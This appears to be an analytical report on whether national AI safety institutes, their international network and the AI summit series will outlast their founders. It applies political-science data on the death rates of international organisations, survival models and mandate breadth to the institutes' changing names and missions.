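# What predicts whether AI safety institutes and AI summits will outlive their founders

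## What are the AI safety institutes and the AI summits, and who founded them?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. The AI summits are international meetings where heads of government and ministers discuss advanced AI with AI companies. Both began in early November 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park and launched the first institute there. Other governments then set up their own institutes, and a network formed to connect them. Later summits took place in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026.

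Sunak lost an election eight months after the Bletchley summit. By April 2025 the leaders who had created the American, Japanese, Canadian and South Korean institutes had also left office. Political scientists have partly answered the question of whether public bodies outlast their founders by counting how often international organisations, informal forums and government agencies close, fall idle or turn into something else. These counts cover different kinds of body, so the AI institutes and summits need to be classified before the counts can be applied to them.

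### What an institute does

AI safety institutes mostly evaluate AI models. Their staff get access to a model, sometimes before the company releases it, and measure how well it can do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer systems. They also build testing tools, study ways to reduce the risks and advise their governments.

For example, researchers at the British body, now the AI Security Institute, compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. On cyber tasks, the leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use this figure to estimate how long only a few companies will have a capability before it is available to everybody.

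Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release and recruiting technical talent into government at salaries below the private sector's. But they consider it a weakness that the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and so depends on the goodwill of the firms it examines.

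Other institutes have a different mix of tasks. CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network*, an overview by a European think tank, describes bodies that evaluate the most advanced models, draft codes of practice and common standards, and try to lead international coordination, with each government largely free to decide what its own institute is for. Singapore named an existing university research centre as its institute. Unlike the others, the European Union's AI Office also enforces law, supervising the makers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.

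Governments are still founding AI safety institutes. On 8 June 2026, Germany decided to create one (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). Three months later, four cities were competing to host it, and larger questions were still open, including its mandate and what should happen when its researchers discover a serious risk (Wählisch, 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*).

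### How the network grew out of the summits

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to link their institutes, according to Digiworld's *Global leaders agree to launch international network of AI Safety Institutes*. CSIS, a Washington think tank, recounts in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* that Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched the resulting network at the summit. The network first met in San Francisco that November, which is why some official accounts date its start to then.

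Between the two events, Kenya joined, while Germany and Italy, which had signed at Seoul, got no seats of their own (IAPS, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*). The members were then Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. India has an institute but is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed the network and made the UK its coordinator (UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The network still had the same ten members in 2026, according to the AI Security Institute (2026), and they met in Seoul in July.

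The number of countries with an institute depends on what counts as one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten besides Britain, but they link to the Seoul agreement, whose ten countries included Britain and some that had not yet set anything up. The table lists only eight institutes and offices with an identifiable founder, plus the network and the summits. For Japan, Singapore, South Korea and India, it uses each institute's original name.

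| Body | Founder | Founded | Present name | Founder in office, December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Rishi Sunak | November 2023 | AI Security Institute | No, left July 2024 |
| US institute | Joe Biden's administration | November 2023 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | No, left January 2025 |
| EU AI Office | European Commission under Ursula von der Leyen | January 2024 | European AI Office | Yes |
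| Japanese institute | Fumio Kishida's government | February 2024 | Japan AI Safety Institute (at founding) | No, left October 2024 |
| Singaporean institute | Lawrence Wong's government | May 2024 | Singapore AI Safety Institute (at founding) | Yes |
| Canadian institute | Justin Trudeau's government | November 2024 | Canadian AI Safety Institute | No, left March 2025 |
| South Korean institute | Yoon Suk Yeol's government | November 2024 | AI Safety Institute (at founding) | No, removed April 2025 |
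| Indian institute | Narendra Modi's government | January 2025 | IndiaAI Safety Institute (at founding) | Yes |
| Institute network | Gina Raimondo, with the governments that signed at Seoul | May 2024 | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | No, left January 2025 |
| AI summit series | Rishi Sunak | November 2023 | None fixed; each host picks a title | No, left July 2024 |

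The founders of seven of the ten bodies have left office. These cases provide less evidence than seven independent ones would, because they come from only five changes of leadership. Sunak's departure accounts for two of them, and so does the end of the Biden administration. Von der Leyen, Modi and Wong all won new terms in 2024 or 2025, so the bodies they created have not yet had to survive a founder's departure.

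### Three kinds of body

Researchers who study how organisations die work with separate populations, and a finding about one does not automatically carry over to another.

Each of the seven national institutes in the table belongs to a single government, which creates it, staffs it, pays for it and can reorganise it. Some have a firmer legal footing than others, but the decision to keep or close each one is made within one political system.

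A formal intergovernmental organisation has three or more member states, a legal agreement between them, and regular meetings organised through an independent body such as a secretariat. NATO and the International Atomic Energy Agency are examples. *Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) takes this standard definition from the Correlates of War project, a long-running collection of data on international politics. No AI body in the table meets it. The EU has treaties and a large permanent staff, but the AI Office is one unit inside the EU's executive, much like a national agency inside a ministry. Much of the statistical work on organisational death concerns formal organisations, so it can serve only as an analogy for the AI bodies.

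An informal intergovernmental organisation has no treaty or secretariat. Vabulas and Snidal define it as a high-level association of three or more states that have explicitly shared expectations and meet repeatedly. The G20 is the best-known example. Their dataset identifies 149 such bodies created since 1815, but it ends in 2017, before the first AI summit, so classifying the summits means applying their rules to a case they did not code.

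The summit series meets those rules fairly easily. Vabulas and Snidal require regular participation by heads of government, ministers or ambassadors with authority to make political commitments, and such people do attend the AI summits. Membership may vary between meetings, and companies may join provided that states remain the primary members. A joint declaration is enough to show shared expectations, and 28 countries and the EU endorsed one at Bletchley without creating any legal obligation. Meetings need no timetable as long as the participants expect more of them; at Bletchley, South Korea and France had already agreed to host the next two. The series has no headquarters, and each host organises its summit with its own officials. Vabulas and Snidal treat a rotating host that supplies a "temporary secretariat" as a common sign of an informal organisation.

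Two of Vabulas and Snidal's exclusions come closer to ruling out the AI summits as an informal organisation. The first covers the foreign-policy initiatives of a single state, such as China's Belt and Road Forum. The AI summit was very much a British initiative in November 2023, but this objection lost most of its force once other governments took over the hosting. The second covers conferences with a specific purpose and a limited life, such as the nineteenth-century conferences on the international monetary system. It is less clear whether this one applies, because the AI summits have never had a fixed purpose that could be called either finished or permanent. But the G7 started in much the same way. Its first summit, at Rambouillet in 1975, was meant as a single event, and Vabulas and Snidal still count the group as an informal organisation.

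The institute network is harder to classify, but it is best described as a transgovernmental network, a link between parts of governments below the political level. It resembles an informal organization in Vabulas and Snidal's sense because it has no treaty, and a coordinator rather than a secretariat. But they exclude networks of lower-level officials who settle technical questions and cannot commit their governments politically, and they mention the word "network" as a typical warning sign. The network's founding document, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement*, describes its members as "the leadership of our respective AI safety institutes and offices", who are officials and technical experts. Ministers launched the network but do not run it, so survival rates for bodies like the G20 should not be applied directly to it.

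None of these boundaries is sharp. Vabulas and Snidal call their categories ideal types and list more than two hundred borderline cases that they rejected.

### What it means to outlive a founder

In this report, a body's founder is the leader or government that created it, not its first director. A body outlives its founder if it still exists after that leader or government leaves office. We learn little from changes of director, which are common. The British institute, for example, had an interim director in December 2025 and two new directors by November 2026.

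A founder's departure is a harder test for a body when a political opponent takes over, as happened after Sunak, Biden and Yoon. Kishida and Trudeau handed over to successors from their own parties, who had less reason to undo their work. The British institute has since been through a second handover, in July 2026, when Andy Burnham replaced his fellow Labour politician Keir Starmer (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*).

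"Lasting" can mean several things, because a body's name, staff and original task can survive separately. Britain's institute has replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. Burnham also broke up its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Many of the people are still there, however. Jade Leung, who played a leading part in building the institute, gave up her full-time posts in September but stayed on as vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Henry de Zoete, one of the two directors who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), had been Sunak's adviser on AI. The institute also continues its original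 task, and in October its scientists were evaluating the newest generation of models (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

The American institute's history is less reassuring. It was the AI Safety Institute under Biden and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation by June 2026, when a congressional committee approved a bill that would have renamed it again (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). By November it was CAISSI. That last change probably reveals little about the body itself, since President Trump had ordered every federal agency in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). It is more telling that officials at the center were recently asked to report informally to a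 White House office, according to an Associated Press story carried by PBS News (*AP sources*, 2026). ABC News's version of the story (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026) describes a tiny division that is still responsible for assessing new AI systems but has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. A measure of survival that counts only whether an institute exists would not distinguish the American institute from the British one.

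Canada's institute has survived and kept its original name. The Canadian AI Safety Institute renewed its partnership with its British counterpart in October 2026, eighteen months after Trudeau left office, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

Vabulas and Snidal give names almost no weight when they count organisations. They record two bodies as one if the second replaces the first, covers the same general issues, shares some members and does not overlap with it in time. The G22, the G33 and the G20 are therefore one organisation in their data. By that rule, the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi are one series. Its continuity can't be judged by its staff either, because it has none between meetings. Only the practice of meeting, and perhaps the first meeting's subject, can outlive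 Sunak.

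## How often do international bodies die, and what counts as death?

About two in five of the formal intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 no longer exist. Among informal ones, such as the G20, only about one in eight has died. Most of this difference disappears when one applies the same definition of death to both groups and allows for their ages. The raw figures therefore give little reason to think that the AI summit series is safer without a treaty and a secretariat than it would be with them.

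### Where the numbers come from

Much of the research starts from Correlates of War's *Intergovernmental Organizations (v3)*, a list of formal organisations from 1815 to 2014. It records memberships every five years up to 1965 and every year after that, so an organisation that was founded and dissolved between two of the early dates could be missing.

The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used an earlier version of the list to make the fullest count of deaths. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) cites her main finding that 218 of 561 organisations (39%) have ceased to exist. The count covers formal organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and gives their status as of 2015. She checked the list against yearbooks, treaty collections and the organisations' own websites, dropped twelve entries that did not meet the definition and added 43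 missing ones.

Debre and Dijkstra studied whether features of an organisation's design help it to survive. This meant reading founding treaties one at a time, so they used a sample of 150. They sorted 534 organisations by policy field and region, drew at random from each combination in proportion to its size, and then added six prominent organisations that the draw had missed, including the UN, NATO and the International Monetary Fund. By 2014, 61 of the 150 had ended, or 41%. All six additions still exist, and without them the figure would be 42%.

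Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied a narrower group of seventy economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. Each had a secretariat and aimed for at least free trade among its members. She classified the organisations year by year, so one could become inactive in her data and later recover.

The main source on informal organisations is Vabulas and Snidal's dataset. They began with the *Yearbook of International Organizations* and added cases from experts, diplomatic sources, and lists of alliances and global summits.

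### Five ways for an organisation to end

The full count of 561 distinguishes five modes of death.

| Mode | What happens | Deaths | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succession | A new body takes over some or all of the functions | 61 | The League of Nations, followed by the UN |
| Dissolution | The members agree to close the organisation | 58 | The Warsaw Pact, 1991 |
| Desuetude | Activity stops without any formal decision | 48 | The Conference of Independent African States, after 1963 |
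| Merger or absorption | The organisation joins another or disappears into it | 40 | Two European space bodies that became the European Space Agency, 1975 |
| Expiry | The founding treaty runs out | 4 | The European Coal and Steel Community, 2002 |

The few remaining deaths are of unknown type. Of the 218 dead organisations, 101 were replaced by a successor or merged with another body, so in nearly half the cases at least some of the work could carry on elsewhere. Fewer than a quarter faded away.

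A body counts as having been succeeded by another only if its membership, mandate or function changes significantly. As with informal organisations, a change of name alone does not count as a death.

Researchers still disagree about individual cases. The United States set up the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation in 1948 to coordinate the Marshall Plan, its aid programme for rebuilding Europe. In 1961 it became the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), with the same Paris headquarters, largely the same members and a new mandate. Debre and Dijkstra record this as a failure because they count an organisation as failed if it dies, is replaced by a new one or is integrated into an existing one. Their sample has 36 deaths, 16 replacements and nine integrations, for a total of 61 failures. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, describes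 the same events as a recovery, in which an organisation lost its purpose and found another.

Some of the five modes do not apply to the AI summit series, which has no treaty that could expire and no legal existence for its members to dissolve. A new forum could succeed it or an existing one could absorb it, but it is most exposed to desuetude, which is also the slowest to confirm. The *IGO codebook v2.1*, which accompanies the Correlates of War list, requires an organisation to hold a plenary session at least once every ten years. Unless an informal organisation's history gives a clear end date, Vabulas and Snidal likewise wait for ten years without activity before they call it dead, and then date the death to its last meeting. If the New Delhi summit of February 2026 turned out to be the last, the series could count as alive until 2036, and researchers would then date its death to 2026.

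The reason for such patience is that inactive organisations sometimes revive. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African economic organisation, held meetings until 1994, when Libya refused to take over the rotating presidency. An attempt to hold a summit in 2001 collapsed after the Moroccan foreign minister stayed away. Then, in 2012, after the Arab Spring, the group met in full for the first time in eighteen years, as Gray recounts. The AI summits could stall in the same way, since they also depend on a next host accepting its turn. But such revivals are unusual, and in the full count, most organisations that showed no sign of activity for more than ten years stayed inactive.

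When the records are wrong, they probably overstate survival. The *IGO overview of changes in v2.3*, a log of corrections to the Correlates of War list, mentions guidance to treat organisations as alive unless someone had confirmed their death. Gray gives the example of the Organization of Central American States, which folded after 1973 and re-emerged under another name only in 1993. A dataset published in 2002 shows it existing continuously from 1951 to 1992. The fullest count drew on many other sources and should contain fewer such errors, but it is still more likely to have missed a death than to have recorded one that didn't happen.

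### Alive, dead or zombie

Gray calls an organisation a zombie if it keeps its office open and goes on meeting but achieves nothing. To identify zombies, she had to measure achievement as well as activity, so she chose economic organisations. Their members have all said that they want more trade with each other, and trade can be counted.

She first used a gravity model, a standard equation in economics, to estimate how much trade to expect between each pair of member countries. In the model, trade rises with the size of the two economies and falls with the distance between them, with adjustments for a common language, a shared border and colonial ties. She then subtracted expected trade from actual trade and added up the results for each organisation and year.

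An organisation counted as alive in a given year if it held at least one meeting and its members traded at least as much as expected. It counted as a zombie if it showed some activity but its members traded less than expected. It counted as dead if the *Yearbook of International Organizations* did not list it or described it as inactive, whatever the level of trade. By these definitions, about 52% of the observations were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

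These percentages are shares of organisation-years, so an organisation that spent ten years alive and ten as a zombie contributes ten observations to each group. The 10% therefore cannot be compared with the 39% in the full count, which is the share of organisations that had ended by a fixed date. The 38% also does not mean that 38% of the seventy organisations are permanently zombies, because organisations can move in both directions. The Arab Maghreb Union went from zombie back to alive in 2013, and the Mano River Union in West Africa went from dead to zombie when it began to meet more often in 1992.

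The 38% figure is only as good as trade is as a test. The Economic Community of West African States, founded in 1975, never did much to free trade. In 1990 it turned to security and intervened in Liberia's civil war, and Gray says its peacekeeping structure came to be widely regarded as Africa's most effective. Measured by trade alone, it could look like a zombie while doing important work. Gray accepts that organisations may find new missions, or be useful because officials get to know each other at meetings, and she tries to allow for other activities in her statistical tests. Trade can also fall short for reasons outside a secretariat's control. The 38% is therefore an estimate of how often economic organisations kept operating while falling short of their original purpose, and some of them may still have been useful.

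Even so, the finding is a problem for any count that divides bodies only into living and dead, since it would record almost all the zombies as survivors. Gray's original method does not carry over to AI safety institutes, because nobody has a gravity model for them. There is no accepted estimate of how many models an institute of a given size should test, or how many dangerous flaws it should find.

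### Comparing a body with its own past

Gray's more recent brief, published by United Nations University in August 2026, offers a way around this by comparing an organisation with its own past instead of an outside benchmark. Gray asks whether a body is meeting more or less than it used to, and whether it is producing more or less of what its mandate calls for. Meetings can range from summits to technical working groups. Output includes decisions, reports, monitoring and practical projects, and she suggests choosing different measures for different kinds of body. A court, for example, might be judged by the cases it resolves.

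The answers place the body in one of four states: life, stagnation, change or decline.

| | Fewer meetings | About as many meetings | More meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Less output** | Decline | Stagnation | Stagnation or transition |
| **About as much output** | Stagnation | Life | Stagnation or transition |
| **More output** | Change | Change | Life (growth) |

Placing a body in the grid takes some judgement. A body whose meetings and output both hold steady belongs in the "life" cell, but Gray would call it stagnant if both were steady at a very low level. More meetings without more output can mean that members are going through the motions, or that they are negotiating a reform that has not yet produced anything. Telling these two apart requires observing the body over several periods.

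Her account of the OECD's predecessor shows how the method works. In its early years the organisation met often, allocated aid and monitored recovery, so it counted as alive. When Marshall Plan money ran down in the 1950s, it kept meeting, but its output fell and talks on a European free trade area failed, so it counted as stagnant. The meetings still gave governments a place to negotiate a new role, and after 1961 the renamed organisation began to produce economic data, country reviews and policy advice. The World Bank changed in a similar way but kept its name. In the 1950s it lent for a narrow range of infrastructure and energy projects, and in the 1960s it built up economic research and became a broader development institution.

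Stagnation can also last indefinitely. The Caribbean Community has regularly issued plans and communiqués since 1973, but its members often fail to carry them out. Gray finds that some of its specialised agencies, in areas such as public health and disaster management, now have clearer mandates and more capacity than the Community itself. Something similar could happen with AI if the summits became routine while the institutes kept testing models together. The West Indies Federation, also in the Caribbean, is a clear case of decline. It began in 1958 with ten territories, lost Jamaica in 1961 and Trinidad and Tobago soon afterwards, and had collapsed by 1962.

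Gray separates two causes of weak output because they call for different remedies. Sometimes member governments do not want to authorise anything significant, so extra staff will not help. In other cases they want action, but the organisation lacks the people or skills to deliver it. She also warns against treating activity as success, since a busy body may accomplish little. A dormant body may still be worth keeping because it cheaply preserves legal authority and experience.

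Gray's framework has not been tested as a forecasting tool. Its case studies cover bodies whose fates Gray already knew, and it gives no figures on how often stagnant bodies recover or die. It is also hard to apply to young bodies. The AI summit series has met only four times, which provides a weak baseline, and any new body may be unusually busy in its first year or two. If later activity is compared with that early period, settling into a routine will look like decline.

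Gray's scheme can still distinguish the American institute from the British one, which a count of survivors cannot. The American institute's decision to stop publishing research would count as a fall in output and so suggest stagnation, unless the institute was still doing work that outsiders cannot see, such as testing models in confidence for its government.

### How to read a death rate

The hazard rate is a better starting point for predicting how long a new organisation will last than the share of organisations that have died so far. That share is a poor guide because it mixes bodies founded in 1850 with bodies founded in 2000. The hazard rate is the chance that a body still alive at a given age will die in the next period, estimated as the number that die during the period divided by the number alive at its start.

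In the full count, 47 of the 561 organisations (8.4%) died within ten years of their founding. That is equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.9% a year.

Calculations of this kind often run into right-censoring, which means that the final ages of many bodies are unknown because they are still alive when the study ends. An organisation founded in 1990 and still operating in 2015, for example, is known only to have lasted at least 25 years. Right-censoring does not affect the 8.4%, because the youngest organisations in the count date from 2005 and the records run to 2015, so the records cover at least ten years for each one. The true figure may still be a little higher than 8.4% because of the ten-year rule for inactivity. An organisation that began in 2001 and last met in 2008 had been inactive for only seven years by 2015, so it could still be counted as alive.

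A formal organisation with this level of risk has roughly a 97% chance of surviving its first three years. The AI summits and the oldest institutes turned three in November 2026. They do not closely resemble formal organisations, but even if they did, reaching that age would be very weak evidence about their prospects, because almost every such organisation reaches it.

Organisations seem more likely to die in their second decade than in their first. In the full count, 51% of all deaths, or about 111, came within twenty years of founding. Subtracting the 47 in the first decade leaves about 64 in the second. Since 514 organisations were still alive at age ten, the risk of death in the second decade was at least 12.5%, or about 1.3% a year. This is a minimum because of right-censoring. Organisations founded after 1995 had not reached age twenty by 2015, so some second-decade deaths had yet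 to happen.

The low risk at the very start fits a little awkwardly with the phrase "infant mortality", which Debre and Dijkstra use for the high risk that young organisations face. In their sample, the risk is high for the first twenty or thirty years and steadies at around age forty. One possible reason for the low initial risk is that governments seldom want to close something they have just created. A body may also need time to lose its original supporters. The data do not show whether either explanation is right.

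The mean age at death in the full count is 23 years, while the median survival time in Debre and Dijkstra's sample is about 65 years. The two groups of organisations are not very different, since about 40% of each had ended. The figures differ mainly because the mean age at death leaves out organisations that still exist, while the median survival time takes them into account.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a researcher follows five organisations. One closes at age 5 and another at age 10. The other three are still running when the study ends, one at age 8 and two at age 30. The mean age at death is 7.5 years, which ignores the three survivors.

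The Kaplan–Meier method, which Debre and Dijkstra use, counts each surviving organisation for as long as the researcher could observe it. In the example, one of the five organisations dies at age 5, so the surviving share is 4/5. Only three are still under observation at age 10, because the study ended when one survivor was eight. One of the three dies, and the surviving share becomes 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%. In general, the surviving share at a given age is the product of (1 − d/n) for every age up to that age at which a death occurs, where d is the number of deaths at that age and n is the number of organisations still under observation. The median survival time is the age at which the surviving share falls to one half, which has not happened by age 30 in the example.

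The organisations that failed typically did so at about 23 years old, but a new organisation should be expected to last longer than that, because many organisations in the sample survived. The 65-year median is closer to what a forecaster needs. However, only organisations founded by 1949 could have reached 65 when the sample's records ended in 2014, so the later part of the estimate rests on bodies from a different era. Organisations founded since 1990 may survive at different rates.

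These rates are also averages over calm and violent times. About 5% of existing formal organisations ended in the 1980s, compared with 29% in the 1940s. The risk varies with an organisation's mandate and the size of its staff.

### Are informal bodies really so durable?

Vabulas and Snidal describe informal organisations as remarkably durable. Of the 149 they studied, only 19 (13%) had died without replacement by 2017, while 36 had become more formal and 94 had carried on as before. They find this durability surprising because governments can abandon an informal organisation by no longer turning up, whereas a formal one has permanent officials with a strong interest in defending it.

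One suggested explanation for why informal bodies last is that they are easy to adapt. France, Germany and Poland set up the Weimar Triangle in 1991 to support political reconciliation. Ten years later the group was helping Poland to join the EU. Relations cooled after Poland's change of government in 2015, and in 2018 the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, tried to revive the group to discuss energy, Russia and refugees. None of these changes required a treaty amendment. The AI summits have also shifted their emphasis from one host to the next, so the same explanation could apply to them.

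The apparent durability of informal bodies may partly reflect how deaths are counted. The 39% for formal organisations includes every merger and succession, while the 13% for informal ones excludes bodies that had a successor or became more formal. The table shows how much the result depends on the definition.

| Group | What counts as an ending | Ended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 561 formal organisations | Any of the five modes | 218 | 39% |
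| 561 formal organisations | Dissolution, desuetude or expiry | 110 | 20% |
| Sample of 150 formal organisations | Death, replacement or integration | 61 | 41% |
| Sample of 150 formal organisations | Death only | 36 | 24% |
| 149 informal organisations | Death without replacement, ten-year rule | 19 | 13% |
| 149 informal organisations | Death without replacement, five-year rule | About 27 | 18% |
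| 149 informal organisations | Death or formalisation | 55 | 37% |

If only organisations that ended without handing over their work count as dead, 20% or 24% of formal bodies have died, compared with 13% or 18% of informal ones. The higher informal figure comes from Vabulas and Snidal's own check, which counts a body as dead after five years without a meeting. It implies that about eight more bodies had not met for between five and ten years.

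The last row uses a harsher standard, counting an informal body as ended when it becomes formal, just as the full count does when a successor replaces a body. Few governments would regard becoming formal as failure. Of the 36 bodies that did so, 21 gained a permanent secretariat, four gained a treaty and eleven gained both. Those that gained both took more than twenty years on average, so it is normal that the AI summits took neither step in their first three years. Vabulas and Snidal know of no formal organisation that has become informal.

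Age accounts for much of the remaining difference. States founded few informal organisations before the 1980s, and the 94 that continue are on average only 19 years old. Vabulas and Snidal advise caution for this reason. A fairer comparison is with formal organisations in their first twenty years. About 20% of those ended in some way. If half of these endings were outright deaths, as they were across all ages, about 10% of the formal organisations died, compared with 13% of the informal ones. This calculation is rough, because some of the informal bodies are much older than twenty and the full count does not yet cover twenty years for its newest organisations. But it gives no reason to think that informal bodies are more durable.

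The data may also leave out some informal bodies entirely, because they may leave behind only a press release, while a formal organisation leaves a treaty even if it achieves nothing. Vabulas and Snidal acknowledge that their search probably favoured bodies that were well established, had many members, came from developed countries or had an internet presence. It would likely have missed a forum that met three times in the 1970s and then lapsed.

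The dataset's definition also excludes some early failures because it requires repeated meetings. If the G7 had stopped after its first summit, the dataset would omit it rather than count it as an early death. The AI summits have already met this requirement, so they are more like the bodies in the dataset than like the many summits that were never repeated.

No one knows how many informal bodies went unrecorded, but a small number could change the result. Adding fourteen, all dead, would raise the informal death rate from 13% to 20%, the share of formal organisations that ended outright. Adding 64 would raise it to 39%. The 13% is therefore best read as a minimum.

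## Does a broad mandate protect a body better than a narrow one?

Broad mandates seem to help international organisations survive, but a narrow technical mandate helps at least as much. The narrow organisations that do badly depend on a single commodity or deal with an issue governments fight over. AI safety institutes do technical work on a subject that governments increasingly treat as a matter of national security, so it is unclear which group they resemble.

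### What the survival models find

The 561 organisations in the full count are grouped by main function: security, economic and political cooperation, social welfare, courts, technical support and research, or general purpose. A general-purpose organisation, such as the EU, clearly works in more than one of these areas. A Cox proportional hazards model estimates hazard ratios, which compare each group's risk of death with that of economic organisations, holding features such as region and size of membership constant.

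Technical and general-purpose organisations have the lowest hazard of death, although the statistical support is weaker for general-purpose ones. Social organisations also have a lower hazard than economic ones. Security organisations have the highest hazard. That result is statistically significant when successions and mergers count as survival, leaving only dissolution, disuse and expiry as deaths, but not when all 218 endings count as deaths.

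When technical bodies end, often in peacetime, they are more likely than security bodies to merge with or be succeeded by an organisation that carries on similar work. Security bodies more often dissolve or fall idle, and governments tend not to replace them. The evidence that security bodies end without a successor is therefore stronger than the evidence that they end more often.

The First World War provides a small test of whether narrow bodies last longer. Of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914, 16 had closed by 1929. The closure rate was 11% for technical organisations, 33% for social ones and higher still for security ones, but the groups were so small that one more closure would have changed these rates noticeably. The survivors included the International Bureau of Weights and Measures and the bodies now called the International Telecommunication Union and the Universal Postal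 Union. All three had narrow subjects, but their members came from around the world, which is also associated with survival.

Debre and Dijkstra tested breadth more directly by dividing their sample of 150 into general-purpose and task-specific organisations. They report that task-specific ones are more likely to die, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of their seven models of death. It also changes with age. In the one significant model, the hazard ratio (HR) of task-specific to general-purpose organisations at age *t* is given by:

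ln(HR) = −6.63 + 3.02 × ln(*t*)

Task-specific organisations are safer until about nine years of age, when the ratio reaches 1, and are increasingly at risk after that. In the other six models, the turning point falls between seven and twelve years.

The exact ratios are not credible. The formula makes a task-specific organisation eleven times as likely to die at age twenty as a general-purpose one, but the sample has only 36 deaths. The direction of the effect is also somewhat uncertain, because Debre and Dijkstra's list of variables does not make clear which group the coefficient describes. The formula above follows their written explanation, that task-specific organisations become more vulnerable every year, and the opposite coding would reverse it. If their explanation is right and also applies to national agencies, a narrow mandate would not put the oldest AI safety institutes at greater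 risk than a broad one until about 2032.

A mandate can also be vague without being broad. Debre and Dijkstra called a founding treaty precise if it clearly specified cooperation in one policy area and included measures to achieve it. They expected vaguer mandates to help organisations survive, because an organisation could take on new work without renegotiating its treaty. In their most detailed model, organisations with vague mandates had a 64% lower hazard of death, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 88% lower to 9% higher, so they could not rule out that vagueness makes no difference.

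### Why both kinds of mandate might help

The usual argument for breadth is that a broad organisation can shift its effort to other tasks when one loses support. Governments have set up many organisations for producers of a single commodity, and these have often been short-lived. The Inter-American Coffee Board lasted from 1940 to 1948, the Union of Banana Exporting Countries from 1974 to 1996 and the Association of Tin Producing Countries from 1983 to 2001. A fall in demand for its one product can remove such a body's reason to exist.

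The argument for a narrow technical mandate is that some services stay useful whoever is in power. Governments that agree on little else still want letters to cross borders and a kilogram to be the same everywhere. Such work also attracts little political attention.

These explanations are compatible, but a broad organisation survives by changing its work and a technical one by continuing it.

Technical work can become political, however. The International Conference for Promoting the Technical Unification of the Railways, founded in 1882, set common standards so that trains could cross European borders. In the First World War, armies moved by rail, and railway standards became strategically important. The conference formally continued to exist, but France and Germany struggled for control of it. It was practically deadlocked from 1914 and dissolved in 1938.

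A technical field can also change too fast for the organisation that serves it. Debre and Dijkstra mention the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, a computing organisation that closed because its field was changing rapidly and UNESCO was competing with it. AI safety institutes could face both problems. Governments now see AI as strategically important, and a test that was difficult for last year's models may reveal little about this year's.

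### How the missions changed

Britain was the first to rename its institute, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, turned the AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and not on freedom of speech. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", which was largely true, since its original plan from November 2023 already included dangerous uses of AI and loss of human control over it. The main subject to lose priority was harm to society, particularly bias.

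The American mission changed more. In May 2024 the US institute's goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good safety practices, and support institutions and coordination around AI safety, according to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The institute planned to test advanced models, write guidelines on evaluating them and reducing their risks, and do technical research. It also planned to work with companies, civil society and other countries.

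After the change of president, the US AI Safety Institute nearly kept the word "safety" in its name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported this plan on 29 May, and said an early draft of the announcement left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. Five days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) instead. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Yet much of the centre's new task list was about national security, including evaluating models for "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

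The list also includes work that was not among the 2024 goals. CAISI was to compare American AI systems with those of "adversaries", look for hidden backdoors and foreign influence in the adversaries' systems, and assess the state of international competition. Its international role was nearly the reverse of the Safety Institute's, which had aimed to coordinate with allies on safety. CAISI was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure American dominance of international standards.

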